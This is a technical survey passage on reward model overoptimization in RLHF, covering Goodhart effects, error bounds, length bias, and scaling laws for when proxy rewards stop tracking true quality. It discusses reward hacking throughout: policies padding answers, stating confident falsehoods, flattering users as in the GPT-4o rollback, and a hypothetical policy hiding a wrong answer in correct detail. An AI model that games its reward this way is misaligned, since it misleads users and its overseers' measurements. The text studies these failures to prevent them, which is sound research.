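The reward model's score r(x,y) differs from the true reward r*(x,y) by an error e(x,y) = r(x,y) − r*(x,y). Out-of-distribution (OOD) exploitation occurs when training makes the policy more likely to produce responses that are rare or absent in the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores too highly. The average error over the policy's responses then grows, so the score overstates how good the policy has become.

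Exploitation is different from overfitting. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An exploiting policy gets better at earning high scores on both old and new prompts, but those scores are only a stand-in for what its developers wanted.

### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting exploitation to do harm rests on four claims:

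1. The reward model learns from one distribution of responses.
2. Its training does not constrain its errors on other responses.
3. PPO moves probability toward high scores, whether or not they are correct.
4. Some responses that gain probability are worse than the ones they replace.

The claim about training data fits the standard pipeline, in which labelers compare responses from the supervised model and perhaps a few others. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) represents the source of these responses as a mixture of policies. A mixture produces a wider range of responses than a single model, but it is unlikely to include many that only a later policy would write.

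The reward model's loss has a term for each pair in the training data and none for any other response, so two reward models with the same loss can disagree about an unfamiliar answer. More data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, regardless of sample size. Still, a trained network scores unfamiliar responses by extending the patterns it learned in training, so many of its scores are right and its mistakes are systematic. For example, if long answers won most of the training comparisons, an unusually long answer will probably get a high score.

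PPO moves the policy toward responses with high scores, including mistakenly high ones, because the formula for the best policy contains the factor exp(r/β). Overrated responses become more common and underrated ones become rarer, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

PPO can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. In a run like InstructGPT's, with about eight responses per prompt, a response that the reward model overrates on just one prompt, and that has a probability of 0.001, would be sampled 0.008 times on average, so PPO would almost certainly miss it. A pattern with the same probability that the reward model overrates on every prompt would appear about 256 times in the run's roughly 256,000 samples, even if training never made it more common. PPO is therefore far more likely to find general habits of length or tone than isolated mistakes. It can also reach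 responses that the initial policy would almost never write, if a series of small changes leads there and each one raises the score. Length is an obvious example, because responses can grow one sentence at a time.

The reward model can overrate a response that is still better than the alternatives, in which case the policy improves even though the score is too high.

### An example with three responses

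Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reward model scores two of them exactly right and overrates the third by 13.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.399 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 8 | −5 |

At β = 1, the best policy weights the responses by 0.6e¹ = 1.63, 0.399e² = 2.95 and 0.001e⁸ = 2.98. Dividing each weight by their sum, 7.56, gives probabilities of 0.216, 0.390 and 0.394. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker optimization, and its last column shows the correlation between proxy and true reward over the responses each policy produces.

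| Policy | Probability of the exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 1.41 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Best policy at β = 4 | 0.5% | 1.49 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| Best policy at β = 2 | 2.6% | 1.69 | 1.36 | −0.63 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 39.4% | 4.15 | −0.98 | −0.97 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward rises slightly at first, because probability moves from the adequate response to the good one. It peaks near β = 4, then falls as the exploit becomes more likely. By β = 2 the true reward is already below its starting point, although the exploit makes up less than 3% of responses and the expected proxy reward looks unremarkable.

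The correlation column shows when the turn comes. For the best policy on a given prompt, the rate at which expected true reward changes as 1/β increases is

dE[r*] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, r*),

the covariance of proxy and true reward under that policy. Stronger optimization helps as long as higher-scoring responses are also better *among those the policy now produces*, and hurts once they are worse. A correlation of 0.70 under the reference model does not settle what happens later.

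Strong optimization is harmless in this example if the scores are right. If the true reward replaced the proxy, the best policy at β = 1 would have an expected true reward of 1.64. Overrating can also be harmless. If the exploit's true reward were 3, the reward model would still overrate it by 5, but the expected true reward at β = 1 would be 2.18.

### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four types, which often occur together, and response length illustrates all four.

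Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the length of an answer depends on how much information it contains and on how wordy its author is. The longest answers in a large collection tend to be both informative and wordy. Choosing them raises the average amount of information, but by less than their length suggests.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to a region where the proxy no longer tracks the true objective as it did before. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns this rule and applies it even to answers so long that more text no longer helps. Gao et al. treat out-of-distribution errors as a form of extremal Goodhart, and mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.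 *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

Causal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant tie to intervention, occurs when changing the proxy does not change the goal. Informative answers tend to be long because facts take up space, but padding an answer adds no facts. Picking the longest of several finished answers relies on the existing link between length and information, while training a policy to write longer answers can break that link.

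Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals. A policy that knew the reward model gave longer responses higher scores could deliberately hide a wrong answer in pages of correct detail. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their results might not extend to models that are. Ordinary exploitation does not require the policy to know anything about the reward model, because the PPO update makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for their scores.

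### Noise alone does not make the true reward fall

Gao and colleagues analyze regressional Goodhart with a simple model in which the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the average true reward of responses with proxy score s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in score that is, on average, a gain in true reward. It is one half when the noise and the true reward have equal variance, and one tenth when the noise has nine times the variance of the true reward. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher average true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for noise that stays within a narrow range, even if it is not normally distributed.

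The conclusion carries over to the penalized optimum, where the weight on each response splits into two factors:

exp((X + Z)/β) = exp(X/β) × exp(Z/β).

Because Z is independent of X, the second factor favors good and bad responses equally. It shifts the policy toward responses with high Z, which inflates the proxy score, while the first factor still shifts probability toward better responses. Lowering β can therefore make the proxy misleading, but it cannot reduce the expected true reward.

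This reasoning requires independence and a finite average of exp(Z/β). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that long-tailed errors can make optimizing a proxy harmful to the goal.

The true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, so independent, well-behaved noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. In the three-response example, the independence assumption fails completely because the only error is on the worst response.

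### Errors already in the labels

A reward model can also misjudge responses because it accurately learned labels that differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues distinguish this problem from a mismatch between the reward model and its labels. Their experiments contain only the mismatch with the labels, because a larger reward model both supplied the labels and served as the ground truth.

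Labelers who don't check citations may prefer an answer that cites a nonexistent paper to one that admits uncertainty, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the first answer highly. This problem exists before training changes the policy. The summarization policies of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied sentences from the article, and may have benefited from a similar shortcut by the labelers.

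New labels on the policy's latest responses can help show whether the error comes from the reward model or from the labels it was trained on. If labelers rate those responses much lower than the reward model does, the reward model has generalized badly, and training it on the new labels should help. If labelers agree with the reward model but experts with time to check the facts do not, the labels are wrong, and collecting more of them will reinforce the error. Random disagreement between labelers is a milder problem than a shared bias because it averages out over many comparisons.

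### Why low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually judge a reward model on a fixed set of test comparisons. The reward model in the three-response example would do extremely well on such a test. Its average absolute error on responses from the reference model is 0.013. When two different responses are sampled from the reference model, it ranks them correctly 99.6% of the time, and the exploit would appear in about four of 1,000 such pairs. But training against this reward model at β = 1 yields a policy with a true reward of −0.98.

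An error of size ε/p on a response with probability p adds only ε to the average error, so the same average error allows larger errors on rarer responses. Training can then make those responses common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem formally and, according to Lamparth and colleagues, shows that a bound on a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, the shortfall between a policy's true reward and the best achievable one.

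Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In the example, doubling the scores at β = 2 would reduce the expected true reward from 1.36 to −0.98, while the test accuracy would stay at 99.6%.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores computed on test data cannot determine whether a correction meant to remove a bias from a reward model will work after optimization. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, but different reference models. Every score computed on the test data, including the true reward, is therefore identical in all four. After optimization, however, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the policy to a different bias in a third, and reduces the true reward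 by overcorrecting in the fourth. Testing responses from the optimized policies can distinguish the cases, provided that the tests measure the true reward and other biases as well as the one the developers meant to remove.

These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often good test scores mislead in practice. But Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which PPO training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

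### A bound on the error after the policy moves

Tang and colleagues derive a limit on how much the error can grow. Let L be the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. Let C² be the average, over that distribution, of the squared ratio between the policy's probability of a prompt and response and the training distribution's probability of the same pair. If the two distributions match, C = 1. Then

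|average error under the policy| ≤ C√L.

The proof starts from the fact that the average error under the policy equals the average, over the training distribution, of the error times the probability ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the root mean square of the error, √L, times the root mean square of the ratio, C.

In the three-response example, √L is 0.41, because an error of 13 occurs with probability 0.001.

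| Policy | C | Upper bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy at β = 4 | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Best policy at β = 2 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 12.5 | 5.13 | 5.13 |

The bound is loose when the policy has barely moved and almost exact when it has moved onto the one response that the reward model misjudges. The second case is the worst case, and optimizing the score tends to push the policy toward it.

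For full-length responses, the guarantee soon becomes too weak to use. If the prompts come from the same source and the training responses come from the reference model, C is at least e^(KL/2), which is about 148 at a divergence of 10 nats. Tang and colleagues scale rewards from 0 to 1, so at that divergence the bound is informative only if the root mean squared error in training is below 0.007. Nobody can check this directly, because L depends on the true reward and labelers provide only comparisons.

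The theory is more useful for separating sources of error. Sampling more prompts and responses during evaluation reduces the noise in the measured reward but doesn't change C√L. Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. A reward model can therefore be less reliable on a mix of prompts that differs from its training mix, even before the policy has changed.

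### Length bias

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking. The most detailed evidence on PPO comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: general questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels derived from upvotes (Stack), and dialogue with automatically generated labels (RLCD).

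To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into 20-token groups by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Any remaining gain came from moving to longer groups. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding responses only for how close they came to a target length. The win rates below are against the supervised model, with language models simulating human judges.

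| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward-model score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length in the comparison data (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
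| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. On Stack, a larger share came from something other than length, possibly because the supervised model's answers were already close to the limit on response length.

The simulated judges' own preference for long answers may explain part of the length-only result, but it cannot explain all of it. On WebGPT, length-only PPO produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so led the policy to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate of length-only PPO on WebGPT fell to 53%.

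A modest preference for longer answers in the data became a strong correlation between length and reward in the reward models. Singhal and colleagues found that the models had low confidence on most training comparisons, and that their high-confidence predictions mostly followed length, even when this made them wrong. Balancing the Stack data by length removed nearly all of the correlation, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens that beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. Balancing barely changed the correlation on RLCD, while on WebGPT it eliminated the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

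How much of this is out-of-distribution exploitation depends on the task. After PPO, RLCD responses were on average twice as long as those in the comparison data, but Stack responses were only 9% longer. Much of the length bias on Stack is therefore a reward-model error on responses of familiar length, so the policy could exploit it without going far from the training data.

The direction of the bias also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on GSM8K. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise, with the largest gap being 81.2% versus 56.2%. A policy trained against one of those four might learn to leave out steps.

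### Confident wrong answers

A reward model that cannot verify a claim has to score it by its wording. If labelers usually preferred confident answers, a wrong answer stated firmly can outscore a correct one with caveats. Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers among the typical results of overoptimization, along with the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score. Rewarding that repetition is clearly an out-of-distribution error, since no labeler would have preferred it. But the reward model may have learned to favor unearned confidence from the labels themselves.

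Lamparth and colleagues ran an experiment on confidence, though with GRPO rather than PPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward to counteract length bias. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds for each.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
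| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and length would have considered the length penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that caveats add length, so the penalty discourages them, and that reward models tend to score text without caveats as confident. They call this reward bias substitution because suppressing one exploitable feature shifts the optimization to another.

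The policy trained with the length penalty was wrong more often and stated slightly more confidence in its answers, though the experiment did not measure fabrication directly. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at the original model's level, so in this setup optimizing the reward model did not by itself make the policy overconfident.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

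*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

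Reweighting could have this effect even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and user ratings score it 2 points above. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on user ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points below the candid one overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points above, and training starts to favor it.

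OpenAI's standard checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in that signal.

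The case is good evidence that reinforcement learning on a flawed reward can produce a harmful policy that passes the usual tests. It is weak evidence about PPO, because OpenAI did not name the algorithm in either statement, and any method that optimizes the same rewards could have had a similar result. OpenAI did not mention OOD errors either. The ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment, in which case the problem was a mismatch between the feedback and users' longer-term interests. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also tentative. The company called it an "early assessment", made several changes at once, and published no experiment that removed them one at a time.

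## How much optimization a reward model can take

In the three-response example, stronger optimization first raised the true reward and then lowered it. To find that turning point for a real reward model, researchers have to measure the true reward at many checkpoints, and human labels for each one are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a larger reward model in place of people. Many later studies follow their method to study overoptimization, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

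### A reward model in place of people

The substitute is called the gold reward model, and its scores define the true reward. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They scored pairs of responses from the policy with it and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons without new human labels. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time and scored its responses with the gold model as well. On their scale, the initial policy averages 0 and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

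They compared two optimizers. One was PPO, almost always without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary responses. The divergence between the two is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

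One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
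| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, while the gold score jumps around. The curves are smooth only when Gao and colleagues average over many questions. The example also shows that people might disagree with the gold model, even though the experiment uses it as the standard. Here, the gold model scores the pothole higher than the usual answer, the sponge.

### The shape of the curves

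The natural measure of the policy's distance from the reference model is d = √KL. For small changes to the policy, KL grows with the square of the change and reward grows in direct proportion to it, so reward should rise in proportion to √KL. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives this explanation for the roughly linear relationship it reports between reward and √KL during PPO training.

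Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward also rises at first but then bends downward. Two formulas describe the gain R over the initial policy:

PPO: R = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimizer. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means the gain runs out sooner.

The PPO curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

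d* = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point a − b log d* equals b, so the peak height is b·d*. The gain returns to zero when log d = a/b, where d is e times its value at the peak and KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak.

The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.4 for PPO, as an illustration.

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
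|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The peak is broad. Stopping at 10 nats gives a gain of 1.71, and stopping at 40 gives 1.66, so missing the peak by a factor of two loses less than 8% of the gain. For larger misses, stopping too late is worse than stopping too early. Stopping at 3 nats, about a seventh of the peak's KL, still gives a gain of 1.35, while continuing to 148 nats, about seven times the peak's KL, leaves no gain.

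The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula is a convenient fit, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold at the very start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this but made predictions at larger distances substantially worse.

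"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. A developer who sees only the proxy score therefore cannot tell where the gold reward peaks.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerate more optimization. In the PPO runs, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as parameter count grew. Because d* depends exponentially on b, even a small drop in b moves the peak substantially. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

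Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit with newer models. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write which one is better. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as proxies. They trained policies with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new pairs of responses from the current policy, and rated the results on an Elo scale. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. The pattern was less regular for judges that reason before they answer: the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

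More comparisons also help, but only if they are new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times barely lowered the test loss, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Raychev and colleagues' results make test accuracy look less reliable. They saved several versions of one reasoning judge during its training and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with a version that had 79.2% accuracy was better than the one trained with a later version that had 82.3%.

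Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. Instead, the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score.

In Raychev and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked soonest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended, around step 460. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL, so a larger policy may just have drifted from the reference model faster. Policies trained with judges that answered directly did not show this pattern.

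### Why KL cannot compare optimizers

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a much higher KL. Best-of-n selects from responses sampled from the original model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and in the runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

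Some of this movement is unrelated to reward. A policy that starts writing "however" instead of "but" moves away from its initial version even if both reward models give the two wordings the same score. A harmful change can also produce only a small KL. In the three-response example, the best policy at β = 2 is only 0.09 nats from the reference model, yet its true reward is already below the starting point.

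A KL limit that works for one optimizer does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, but it later reaches a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

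### Two reward models from one set of human labels

The gold-model method replaces human judgment, so it cannot show when people would notice a decline. Bai and colleagues designed a test that keeps human labels. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then used PPO to optimize policies against the first model and scored those policies with the second, which, like a held-out test set, was not used to train them.

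The two reward models gave similar scores early in training. After PPO had generated about 150,000 responses, the scores began to diverge, and the model that PPO was optimizing gave the higher average. This happened at every policy size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When Bai and colleagues instead trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, the policies trained against small reward models eventually got poor scores from a 52-billion-parameter model.

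The gap shows that the first model has started to overestimate the policy's progress. The policy may still be improving, because the second score can still be rising. The test misses any error the two models share. If labelers in both halves preferred confident answers, both reward models would learn to overrate them, and their scores could agree while the policy got worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

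In a separate experiment, crowdworkers compared versions of a policy saved during training. The policy improved significantly, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because during training the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, while in the human test the models being compared had also written the earlier turns. Scoring the crowdworkers' own conversations removed a large part of the shortfall, so exploitation does not explain all of the gap between predicted and human ratings.

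The limit can also differ between kinds of prompt within one run. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, these policies' scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Their helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. The policies were overoptimized for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness, a difference that an average over all prompts would hide. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

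### How the limit grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit.

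The theory treats alignment as a selection problem. There is a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The initial policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. The new policy can use the M comparisons, but its average divergence from the initial policy must be at most K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain is at most

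s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from K applies even to a policy that knows every reward. A standard inequality in information theory states that, for any t > 0, t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × reward above the mean) under the initial policy. For normally distributed rewards, that logarithm is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2,

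and the best choice, t = √(2K)/s, turns the right-hand side into s√(2K). A budget of 8 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 4 standard deviations.

The limit from M applies even with an unlimited budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can pick the top response among the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the highest of N normal draws is on average at most s√(2 log N) above the mean.

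For example, if p = 0.01 and M = 100,000 comparisons, about 2,000 labeled responses are relevant to each prompt, and the gain cannot exceed 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K relevant responses from this set and picks the highest-ranked one. Since log √M is half of log M, this method falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2 when the budget and the data are large. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result.

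In practice, the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some of the possible gain, while a larger one adds little benefit and risks overoptimization.

The theory explains the limit on the gain better than the later fall. In the proof that the limit is achievable, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the two are equal on average for every policy. Optimizing such a proxy too hard makes the gain level off but never turns it negative. Trained reward models have systematic errors, which can make the gain fall.

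### Testing the law

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison dataset, generated 600 responses to each and paired them off for 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

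They also tested policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt by exp(r/β). This applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to a finite sample. In some runs they added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each formula explains, for five of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimizer | √log M | log M | √M | M |
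|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly. For the smallest proxy, the difference was too small to detect, and log M fit slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √log M for both larger proxies.

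The number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment does not show whether the gains came from more comparisons or from more varied prompts. The gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, but the formula still fit well.

Neither optimizer trained a policy, which is the largest limitation for RLHF. Both chose among responses that the original model had already written, and with 8,192 responses the KL divergence from that model cannot exceed about 9 nats. PPO can produce responses that would almost never appear in such a sample, and Bai and colleagues' runs went far beyond 9 nats. Part of PPO's KL also comes from changes that do not affect the reward. The budget of log(pM) nats is therefore not a stopping rule for PPO. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future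 work.

### Overoptimization without PPO

Best-of-n has no critic, takes no gradient steps and always samples from the same model, so it avoids the instability that comes from changing data. Its gold reward still rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking in such methods as occurring when more optimization past some threshold lowers the true reward while the proxy reward and KL keep rising.

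DPO shows the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak constraint on KL, most of the largest models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fit these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of which optimizer produced the curve.

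DPO can overoptimize because the policy doubles as a reward model, with an implicit reward of β log(π/π_ref). The loss constrains this reward only on responses in the training data. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy can minimize it by splitting its probability evenly between them or by putting almost all of it on C, which no labeler has seen. The policy's double role may also explain why the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately while the largest did so less, since a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

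Training on the policy's own responses is not the cause of overoptimization either. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the same DPO-like loss on either a fixed set of responses (offline) or new responses from the current policy (online). They used four datasets and judged the results with a gold preference model. Both versions' scores rose and then fell, but the online version peaked higher on every dataset and usually scored better at the same KL from the reference model. This agrees with the earlier evidence that fresh samples protect the policy, although the experiment did not include PPO.

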